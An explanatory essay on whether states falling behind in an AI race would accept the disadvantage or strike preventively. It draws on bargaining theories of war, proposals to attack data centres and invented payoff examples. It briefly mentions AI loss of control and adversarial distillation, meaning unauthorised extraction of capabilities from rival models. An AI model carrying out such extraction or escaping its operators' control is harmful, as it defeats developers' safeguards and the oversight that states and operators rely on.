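# Would states facing a decisive AI-enabled disadvantage accept it or escalate?

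## What would a decisive AI disadvantage be, and who might face it?

Artificial intelligence may give one state far more power than its rivals, through a faster-growing economy, better weapons or control of computer networks. A government that expects to fall under a rival's power could accept this or attack while it still can. Political scientists and historians have long argued over what declining states do, and most of the theory in recent writing on AI comes from them. An AI-driven shift in power could be unusually large and quick, but there is serious doubt about whether it will happen at all. Here, "the leading state" means the one gaining a large AI advantage, and "the trailing state" means the one facing the resulting disadvantage.

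### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, because AI that can do AI research can help build a successor that is better at that research, which can then help build the next. This loop is usually called an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive have changed greatly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some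 experts thought superintelligence might arrive the following year.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough power for one actor to get its way against all others and to keep that position. This standard is very demanding because, as Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the leading state would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below the level it would find disastrous. Against a nuclear power, that means stopping nearly every warhead. They think it "not at all clear" that anyone could do this.

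Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to distinguish between a decisive advantage, a large but limited lead, and the mere belief that a rival is close to a decisive advantage.

If the advantage is real and complete, the trailing state can no longer resist, so an attack would achieve nothing. Any action it takes has to come earlier. The danger of war therefore falls mostly before the leading state gains its advantage, when nobody can be sure that it will.

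A state with a large but limited lead may grow faster, spy better and win conventional battles more easily, yet still be unable to disarm or occupy its rival without being ruined itself. Many countries live under leads like this today. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned about the danger of a Chinese lead. In response, Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how a marginal advantage on a frontier model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances still count. It's a good question, and the capabilities that would make such domination possible remain speculative.

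A state can believe that it faces a decisive disadvantage even when no such disadvantage exists. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will hold an overwhelming and lasting lead. *Infinite Potential*, a publication from RAND, the American research institute where both work, describes an exercise there that gives a small illustration. American players read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months, and the players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

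Patell and Guest note that a trailing state will fear for its existence only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that its rival is on track to get one, and that the rival would use it to destroy or subjugate others. Suppose, for illustration, that a government gives each of these a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The combined chance is then one in eight, which is much more risk to national survival than most governments would knowingly leave unaddressed.

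### How AI might produce dominance

The literature describes several routes.

- New weapons: AI that does science and engineering could design offensive or defensive weapons that rivals have no means of matching.
- Cyber power: AI could break into a rival's military, financial and electrical networks and disable them faster than defenders could repair them.
- Defence against missiles: AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile shield without leaks, and so take away a rival's power to retaliate.
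- Explosive growth: a state whose machines do both the research and the work could outproduce everyone else and turn the wealth into armed force.
- Political manipulation: influence operations fitted closely to their audiences could divide or capture a rival's politics without a shot.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Others are far less sure. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

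The routes differ in how much time they leave a rival to respond. A cyberattack could come without notice, while growth would take longer to produce a decisive advantage, even on bold assumptions. In the 2023 survey, more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technological development would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. But ideas would still have to pass through procurement, factories and training before they became military power, so a rival could have years to respond.

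Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the most systematic account of these shifts in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026. In his account, AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing through five mechanisms: economic growth and productive capacity, the information environment, military capabilities, misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. AGI does not automatically bring dominance in this account. The list is broader than the routes to dominance above because some of its mechanisms can hurt the state that has the AGI. A government that loses control of its own system gains no advantage over its rival, and mass unemployment or a domestic struggle over who commands the technology could weaken the leading state just as its laboratories pull ahead.

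Stokes also divides the future into phases, from neither power having AGI to both having it. The trailing state's problem is most severe in between, when only one power has AGI. The leading state might have time to turn better software into factories, weapons and deployed forces if that phase lasts several years, but may not if it lasts a few months.

### What the trailing state could do

SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) presents a stark choice. If AI brings an abrupt and decisive advantage, the weaker side must strike before the window closes or accept permanent inferiority. Real governments would have more options than that. Arranged by how much force they involve, they form a scale:

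1. Submit or align. The trailing state accepts the leading state's terms, or joins its camp in return for protection and access to its AI.
2. Follow and copy. It lets the leading state go first, then buys, imitates or steals what it can.
3. Race harder. It puts more money, chips and talent into its own programme, and perhaps cuts back on safety testing.
4. Build up other forces. It adds warheads, conventional arms or allies, so that an AI lead buys its rival less.
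5. Sabotage. It covertly damages the rival's programme, for instance by hacking a training run or disrupting a data centre's power supply.
6. Limited strikes. It openly attacks a few targets, such as data centres or chip factories, and hopes to keep the fighting small.
7. General war.

"Accept" and "escalate" are the two ends of this scale, and many policies would fall between them. A state can also combine several of these responses. Chinese developers, for example, already follow and race at the same time. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes how some have gained unauthorised access to American models to extract their capabilities, a practice known as adversarial distillation, while building their own systems under export controls that leave them short of computing power.

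The scale ranks responses by force, but a response that uses little force can still be dangerous. Racing harder involves no violence, yet Patell and Guest warn that governments afraid of falling behind may develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly, and the whole world would bear the consequences of an accident. How far the trailing state has moved up the scale also depends on how its target interprets the action. The trailing state may regard a cyberattack on a data centre as sabotage, while the target government may treat it as an act of war.

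An attack could also have either of two motives. A state attacks preventively when it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptively when it thinks the other side is about to attack. Bombing a rival's half-built data centre for fear of what the rival could do in three years would be preventive, while launching missiles because satellites show the rival's bombers fuelling would be pre-emptive. The leading state can calm a fear of imminent attack by standing its forces down, but this does very little to remove a preventive motive, because the trailing state fears strength that the leading state will gain whatever its intentions today.

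AI could prompt both kinds of attack, and one could turn into the other. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. A slow shift in power could then end in a pre-emptive war that neither government had planned.

### Where the race stands, and who could be behind

In late 2026, Chinese AI laboratories are some months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American, with Chinese models trailing by four to fourteen months and by seven on average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.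 One of these, Kimi K3, came out in July and ranked third on an independent index, behind two American models, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Observers disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record, whereas Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described the lag as growing to as much as nine months. Both could be right, since a few percentage points on a test can take many months to close. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so comparisons of public models may understate their lead.

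A lead of some months would become decisive only if something lengthened it. The usual candidate is an intelligence explosion, in which a small initial lead compounds into a much larger one. In that case, China looks like the state most likely to trail. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15%. If AI comes to do most AI research, a country's computing power will roughly determine how many researchers it can employ, and a five-to-one gap would be hard to close.

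The United States could still end up behind. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), summarising a Stanford University report, puts China ahead in research publications and robots, and a country that builds many robots may be the one that turns software into physical production. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China, so a failure at any one firm would set China back less. Any of these strengths might matter more than a lead in models if software progress slows. Beijing's aims may also not be quite what Washington assumes. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

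Some Americans have begun to plan for the trailing position. At the launch of his report in September 2026, Stokes urged US agencies to work out what intelligence they would need before acting to stop China from reaching AGI. A hostile article on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 (2026), *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, lists his options, which range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. He worries, among other things, about a sudden Chinese breakthrough in robotics. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, brought the proposal wide attention. In a passage of the report quoted by the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst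 at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres over what they might one day do. The proposal came from the capital of the country that was ahead, so the temptation to attack preventively is evidently not limited to China or to authoritarian governments.

Describing the competitors as states is a simplification, because private companies build the frontier models. Segal treats the largest laboratories as geopolitical actors in their own right that understand their systems better than the officials who regulate them. A trailing government may have to guess whether its rival's army can use a company's breakthrough. Patell and Guest point out that a government can buy the technology without owning the company, and that foreign officials may assume close ties between them even where few exist.

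### Everyone else

Hardly any state other than the two superpowers can hope to win the AI race. Segal expects that the middle powers will never catch up if frontier AI keeps requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI begins to improve itself. Racing harder, the third option on the scale, is mostly unavailable to them.

The other nuclear states still have bargaining power. Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea can threaten terrible retaliation without frontier AI, so long as their forces survive and get through, and analysts dispute whether AI could change that. Britain and France are already allies of the United States, so aligning with it if it led in AI would change little for them. Russia and North Korea could not count on such mild terms, and North Korea's small arsenal would probably be easier to find and destroy than Russia's.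 The obvious response for states like these is to build up other forces. Rendall and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that weaker states that are losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

States without nuclear weapons have lived for decades beside powers that could destroy them, and most have managed by joining an alliance or avoiding confrontation. A decisive AI advantage would gradually worsen their position. Some hold useful parts of the AI supply chain, and Segal writes that Japan, South Korea, the Gulf states and others hope to specialise in areas such as chips, energy, data centres and talent. This might give them access to AI and some influence over the terms, but probably not independence. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the rapid advance of AI will frustrate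 ambitions for autonomy. Segal adds that AI companies could also cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content rules. Such a state could try to build its own nuclear weapons, but that would take years and might provoke the attack they were meant to deter. For most of these states, the practical decision is which leading state to align with and how early.

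## Why would a state fight now rather than accept a weaker future?

Aligning with a leading state makes sense for a country that was never going to lead. China or the United States would give up far more by aligning, and both could fight instead. War would still be a strange choice, because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining have the best-developed explanation of why a government might choose it anyway.

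### The bargain that should prevent war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average, since each can expect to win $50 and pays $20 to fight. Both do better under any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such a deal is possible because avoiding war saves them $40 in total.

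Suppose the trailing state would win a war with probability p, and fighting would do damage a to it and b to its rival, measured as shares of what is at stake. Both states then prefer peace to war under any division that gives the trailing state between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever war does damage, provided that the governments are not risk-seeking and can divide the stakes finely enough. He considers these conditions mild. States can make the stakes easier to divide by linking one issue to another or by paying, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

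Decline alone therefore doesn't explain why a state attacks. Its rival has every reason to offer concessions to avoid a war, so something must be preventing a deal. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or aims that the other cannot reliably learn. If both players in the example feel certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Talking may not help, since both have a reason to bluff.

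The other explanation is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep its word once it becomes stronger. This could happen even if the two governments knew everything about each other.

### How a coming shift in power spoils the bargain

A trailing state might be able to fight on fairly good terms today but be at its rival's mercy in a few years. To prevent an attack, the leading state has to offer at least as much as the trailing state could expect to win by fighting. It can hand over part of this now and promise the rest for later, but by then the leading state will be strong enough to break that promise. Both governments know this in advance, so the trailing state has little reason to trust the promise and may attack while it still has a chance.

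In this account, both sides correctly judge who is stronger, and neither wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil. Likewise, a state leading in AI could sincerely promise never to attack anyone without easing the trailing state's main worry.

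The trailing state also has a commitment problem. It cannot credibly vow to fight over any new demand, however weak it becomes, because carrying out the vow would be ruinous. If it could, its rival would gain no bargaining power, and the trailing state would have no need to fight now.

A decisive AI advantage would make the leading state's promises especially hard to trust. States that break treaties usually lose trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a state with a decisive advantage would by definition escape these penalties, since nobody else could meaningfully constrain it. According to the post, rivals could not tolerate the chance that superintelligence would be used to subjugate them. But if the leading state could somehow guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave them alone, they would find this far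 more attractive than risking nuclear war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for how large a shift in power must be before bargaining breaks down. Two states divide a set of benefits in each period, and each can secure some minimum for itself by fighting. The benefits left after subtracting both minimums are the surplus that peace saves. Bargaining breaks down when the leading state's minimum rises by more than this surplus from one period to the next. The speed of the change matters because a leading state whose power grows slowly can spread its concessions over many periods, which may be enough to prevent war. If its power jumps, its offers are believable in only one period, and the most it can offer then is all of that period's benefits.

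For very patient governments, Powell's condition reduces to a short inequality. Let Δ be the change in the leading state's chance of victory and w the fraction of the benefits that war destroys. The trailing state attacks if

Δ(1 − w) > w.

If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, attacking now makes sense only if the state's chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is big enough, because the chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 points. When two states are evenly matched and one is about to become unbeatable, the other's chance of winning will fall by 50 points. Attacking then makes sense only if war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake, and most nuclear wars would destroy far more than that.

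This is more reassuring than it should be, because the worst outcome for the loser in Powell's model is getting nothing, and many governments would regard subjugation as worse than that. In the model, even a state certain to lose a war also keeps a share equal to what the war would have destroyed, since its rival would accept that rather than fight. If AI made conquest possible with almost no destruction, most of that share would disappear.

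The same mechanism applies to pre-emptive attacks. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Powell adds that a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he finds none of them reasoning that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. More likely, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals when another problem is already making agreement difficult.

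Some laboratory evidence supports the basic mechanism. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising side made an offer, and the declining side either accepted it or fought. The rising side's odds of winning improved between the stages. Smaller shifts in those odds led to fewer wars, as the theory implies. The players had far less at stake than states do in a war, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

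Even a correct theory of this kind may be poor at predicting which crises will end in war. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### A worked example

A simplified formula brings these ideas together. It is only illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. Count everything the two states are contending over as 1. The trailing state attacks if

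q·p + (1 − q)·s − c > (1 − d)·1 + d·s.

The left side is the value of attacking. The attack has a probability q of stopping the power shift, in which case the trailing state can expect a share p. If the attack fails, the state gets s, its share once the rival dominates. Either way, it loses c from fighting the war.

The right side is the value of accepting. The 1 represents a total concession, in which the leading state gives way on every issue today. This is the best possible offer, and far better than any real government would make. The trailing state has it only until the leading state dominates, and then has s. The weight of that future is d, so a d of 0.9 means that the period after the shift counts nine times as much as the period before it.

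In all four cases here, p is 0.5 and d is 0.9.

| Case | q | c | s | Attack | Accept | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, effective war | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Attack |
| Costly war | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Accept |
| Costly war, subjugation worse than nothing | 1 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.05 | −0.08 | Attack |
| Cheap war that will probably not stop the shift | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Accept |

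In the first case, the trailing state attacks even though its rival has offered it everything. Tripling the damage it expects from war deters it, unless it also expects subjugation to be worse than nothing. A government's expectations of life under its rival can therefore matter as much as the damage it expects from war. The fourth case is probably the most relevant to AI. If the leading state could rebuild its data centres within a year, or if its researchers' knowledge were what mattered, an attack would not be worthwhile even if it did the attacker little harm.

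A state can also dread the future while doubting that an attack would succeed. With q at 0.4, c at 0.15 and s at −0.2, attacking is worth −0.07 and accepting −0.08. Attacking is slightly better, so the trailing state attacks even though it thinks the attack will probably fail. A frightened government could rationally take such a gamble.

Any of three small changes to the first case would lead the trailing state to accept. If power shifts more slowly, so that d falls to 0.6, accepting is worth 0.40 and is better than attacking, because the trailing state has longer to enjoy its rival's concessions. If the trailing state is already so weak that p is only 0.2, attacking is worth 0.05 and it accepts. Preventive war tempts states that still have something to lose, which is one reason to worry more about China or the United States than about most middle powers. The trailing state would also not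 attack if it could count on keeping about 28% of what matters to it under its rival's dominance. Guarantees could raise s to that level without being perfect or permanent. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect the advantage to be temporary need confidence in the leading state's restraint only until the situation changes.

The formula assumes that a state which attacks and fails will receive the same s as a state that never attacked. This probably overstates the value of attacking, since a leading state that has just lost its data centres would be likely to treat the attacker more harshly. But the formula also leaves out the cost of deterrence in peacetime, which can make war more attractive. Powell describes how a state might go to war even though it could deter its rival indefinitely, because doing so would cost too much. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of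 state that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose. A trailing state that had to keep adding warheads and decoys to offset each advance in AI might reason similarly.

A country's rulers make these calculations, and Powell shows how their interests can diverge from the country's. A ruling group may choose a war that leaves the country poorer if victory would improve its own chance of staying in power, because it prefers a large share of a smaller total. This is more likely when the group expects to win, when war would do little damage, and when losing office would hurt it most.

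### When nobody is sure the shift is coming

The argument so far has assumed that both governments can foresee the future. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop this assumption and also change the assumed cause of shifts in power. Earlier models attributed these shifts to economic growth, which happens whatever the rival threatens. Debs and Monteiro observe that most large and rapid shifts come instead from military investments, which a government can choose not to make.

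The result depends on whether the rival can see the investment. If it is perfectly visible, there is peace, because the government knows that building the weapon would bring an attack and so does not build it. If the government can hide the programme, it may be tempted to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake, whose account of the 2003 Iraq War Debs and Monteiro dispute, explains that the model depends on new capabilities taking time to affect the military balance, which gives the rival time to attack. The temptation to do so grows if war would be effective and bring few losses, and if the programme is hard to see.

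A trailing state might attack on little evidence that its rival will dominate. In the first case in the table, an attack is worth 0.35. Suppose the trailing state would keep half of everything if the rumours of its rival's coming dominance were false. Waiting is then worth 0.50 if they are false and 0.10 if they are true. The trailing state does better by attacking once it gives the rumours more than a 37.5% chance of being true, so it could start a war over a threat that it thought was probably not real and that did not in fact exist. Doubling the cost of war to 0.30 would raise the threshold to 75%. At the one-in-eight chance that came from combining three coin-flip doubts about AI dominance, waiting would be worth 0.45, so the trailing state would wait, although it would attack if it were certain that its rival would dominate.

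AI does not fit neatly into either kind of model. A secret state project to build superintelligence would be a military investment of the sort Debs and Monteiro have in mind, and a credible threat of attack might deter it. But companies are building today's frontier models largely to sell them. A government that stopped them under threat would lose economic growth and medical advances as well as the military edge it had hoped for, and it might not accept that its companies' products were a weapons programme. Visible investments lead to peace in the model only if the leading state is able and willing to stop. If it is not, the trailing state might only learn from better information how urgent the matter has become. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* mostly favours more transparency but warns that learning more about a rival's AI could make a state more worried.

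### Bargaining over the source of power

One objection is that the leading state could avoid an attack by agreeing to a smaller shift in power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that in a model where both sides are fully informed, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over what determines their power. States do sometimes bargain like this, by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning armament programmes. It is in the leading state's own interest to settle for a smaller advantage that it can keep if a larger one would provoke an attack.

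Fearon had already accepted that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which a state that won territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. The equivalent for AI might be a limit on computing power, or a transfer of chips or models to the trailing state. The objection therefore succeeds in theory, but its success in practice depends on whether states can measure, divide and hand over AI capability.

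One difficulty is that power may shift in large jumps. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. If each small piece of land changes the odds of victory only a little, the states never fight. Instead, one makes a series of demands that leave the other just indifferent between resisting and giving way. The result is peace, though it may amount to a slow surrender for the state giving way. War becomes possible if one piece, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in the odds. In Powell's version, war is certain only if the jump is at least w/(1 − w), where w is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If that share is 20%, the threshold is again 25 percentage points. He considers jumps this large implausible for territory.

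Small concessions that cause large shifts in power are less implausible for AI. Two governments might trade computing power in small amounts for years and then reach a point where slightly more of it would let AI take over its own development. The resulting intelligence explosion would give one side a large advantage, and nobody would know in advance how much computing power would trigger it. If AI progress stays gradual, as it may, this difficulty mostly disappears and the prospects for a bargain look much better.

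Concessions can also frighten the state making them. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to press for more, and a costly war followed that neither side had wanted. A leading state might likewise fear handing its best model to a rival or letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories. Even under a limit on chips, the leading state could make hidden progress by finding better algorithms for the chips it kept. Chadefaux assumes complete information, which states are far from having about each other's AI research.

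### If racing makes sense, does attacking the racer?

In November 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responded a month later, arguing that a race makes sense only if two things are true: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act to protect their survival. But if both are true, the paper argues, China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack it before it was finished.

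Katzke and Futerman think the leading state could escape this conclusion in only three ways. Its rivals might not have realized what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to race them. It might keep the project secret, but a project on this scale would show up in its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time for safety. Rivals who could steal the research through espionage would keep up, leaving the project with no lead, while rivals who could not would have more reason to attack.

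This argument is hard to answer as an objection to people who call for a race and treat its dangers as an afterthought, but it is much weaker as a prediction of war.

The trailing state would have to attack before the superintelligence existed, while the leading state's nuclear weapons still worked. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as badly as letting its rival win. Their argument therefore relies on a limited attack, by cyber, conventional or perhaps tactical nuclear means, that the attacker expects to stay limited. To apply the formula, suppose the trailing state would lose 0.05 from a limited strike and 1, as much as everything at stake, from escalation. With the other numbers from the first case, it would strike if it put the risk of escalation below about 37%. If the strike had only a 60% chance of stopping the project, that limit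 would fall to about 16%. So a rational government might accept a high risk of catastrophe, but only if it was confident that the strike would work.

That confidence may be hard to gain. Destroying a few data centres achieves little if the leading state can move its work elsewhere, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would succeed.

They also think that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war. Katzke and Futerman would reply that if a rival is unaware of the threat, there is no case for racing. But a leading state may push ahead for commercial reasons, or because it expects its rival to recognize the threat later. Policymakers' disbelief might also stop protecting against war when that protection is most needed. Rendall and colleagues think states might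 risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, much as the United States risked it over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

Katzke and Futerman think war can be avoided, and they expect governments that understand these dangers to prefer mutual restraint. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even rough monitoring could give it enough confidence to do so.

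This result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which is low because Katzke and Futerman expect even a lone winner to face a serious risk of losing control of its AI or of its own democracy. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

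*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the more pessimistic reading. It describes a "suicide region" in which each state expects to lose by racing but races anyway because it expects to lose even more by coming second. Voluntary pauses fail in this model because they don't change the payoffs. In the trust dilemma, inspections can work without changing the payoffs because each side only has to believe that the other is holding back.

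Katzke and Futerman give an example that lies between the two. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that abstaining carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares only about national survival would build it. An agreement that reduced the risk of China building it to below 10% would make that government stop, as long as its leaders regarded losing control of their own system as being as bad as losing to China.

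## Why do leaders who are losing fight on, and when do they stop?

A government that expects to lose the AI race is in much like the position of one that is losing a war. It can settle while it still has something to bargain with, or hold out and risk a worse result. Many governments have held out long after their prospects turned bad. They may not have believed they were losing, they may have distrusted the winner, or their leaders may have expected peace to ruin them personally. Each reason is the basis of a different theory of how wars end, and all three influenced Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1945.

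### Learning who is stronger

If a bargain fails because both sides feel sure they will win, fighting can solve the problem by proving one of them wrong. The historian Geoffrey Blainey called this the "stinging ice of reality".

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war over a fixed number of military objectives. The two sides take turns proposing a settlement. If an offer is rejected, they fight a battle and the winner takes one objective before the next offer. The war ends when they agree or when one side holds every objective. One government knows the true odds of winning each battle, while the other does not know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or very strong. If both knew the odds, they would settle on the first offer and never fight.

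The uninformed government learns from battles and from its opponent's offers and refusals. Nobody can fake a battle, but luck affects its outcome. Offers and refusals can reveal more than a battle does, although a weak state may make a tough demand to look strong.

Even a government close to total defeat can be unsure whether its army is weak or unlucky, because a single battle is weak evidence. In an invented example, each side starts with five of ten objectives, and the winner of each battle takes one from the loser. A government thinks its army is equally likely to have a 60% or a 40% chance of winning each battle. With the better odds, the army would win the war about 88% of the time, and with the worse odds about 12%. Yet losing one battle should raise the government's belief in the worse odds only from 50% to 60%. Even when it has lost four more battles than it has won, and holds a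 single objective, it should still see about a one-in-six chance that its army has the better odds.

Slantchev's principle of convergence is that fighting is no longer useful once the two sides agree on how likely each outcome is. They don't have to agree on who will win, so a government may settle while it still has some hope of victory. It may also start a war that it expects to lose, if its enemy overestimates it and will make concessions for an early peace. Slantchev (2006) later corrected an error in his proof that the fighting can last just long enough to reveal what the informed side knows.

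Others reach similar conclusions with simpler models. Filson and Werner (2007), in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, call the settings of their earlier work simple. In their 2002 model, each battle uses up some of the two states' limited resources, and only the uninformed state makes offers. War can begin because that state underestimates its opponent, which then fights to show that it need not concede so much. Slantchev points out that they solved the model only for wars of at most two battles.

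This account explains short wars well, and most wars last less than six months, but it has trouble explaining long ones. In Korea the front settled into stalemate in 1951, and for the last fifteen months of the war the treatment of prisoners was the only issue blocking a ceasefire. Neither side can have been learning much about the other's army by then. Elizabeth Stanley's *Paths to Peace* attributes such delays to domestic politics. Leaders may profit from a war, receive bad information about it, or want to stop when an ally or a faction at home won't let them. She argues that Stalin kept China fighting and that his death in March 1953 made peace possible. In a review of her book, Slantchev doubts that Stalin could have kept the Chinese in a war they wanted to leave. He suggests that President Eisenhower's readiness to escalate may be a simpler explanation for the ceasefire.

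In Slantchev's model, governments that value the future more are willing to fight longer, because better terms will benefit them for longer. A settlement over AI might determine relations between two powers for generations, so a patient government would have a strong reason to hold out for a good one.

### Distrust of the winner

A losing government may know exactly how weak it is and still refuse to settle. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2009) accepts that governments learn about the balance of power from combat, but adds that they may fight on because they fear the enemy will break a peace agreement. Reiter observes that many Japanese leaders knew as early as the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942 that they had lost, yet Japan refused to negotiate for years.

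The same distrust can make a winner fight on. As Reiter explains, a winner that annexes its enemy, occupies it or installs a new government no longer has to worry about its enemy breaking an agreement. By his count, about a quarter of the wars between 1815 and 1992 ended this way.

Reiter gives several reasons why most wars stop earlier. One side may lose hope of victory or expect its losses to rise steeply if it fights on. A side may capture territory that makes a future attack on it harder, or an outside power may guarantee the settlement. Slantchev finds these reasons plausible but asks why states must fight first, since they could foresee the losses, divide the territory or invite a guarantor before the first battle. His objection leaves a gap in the theory, but it also implies that whatever ends such wars might sometimes prevent them.

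Wars that follow a large shift in power are unusually hard to settle. Estimates for interstate wars since 1816 suggest that a war is typically settled in about three months if the balance of power moved little in the preceding decade, but that fewer than a quarter are settled within two years if it moved a great deal. These estimates rely on a crude measure of power that includes population and steel production, and they capture past shifts rather than fears about future ones. The pattern still makes sense, because a state that attacked to stop its own decline gains nothing from a ceasefire that lets the decline resume.

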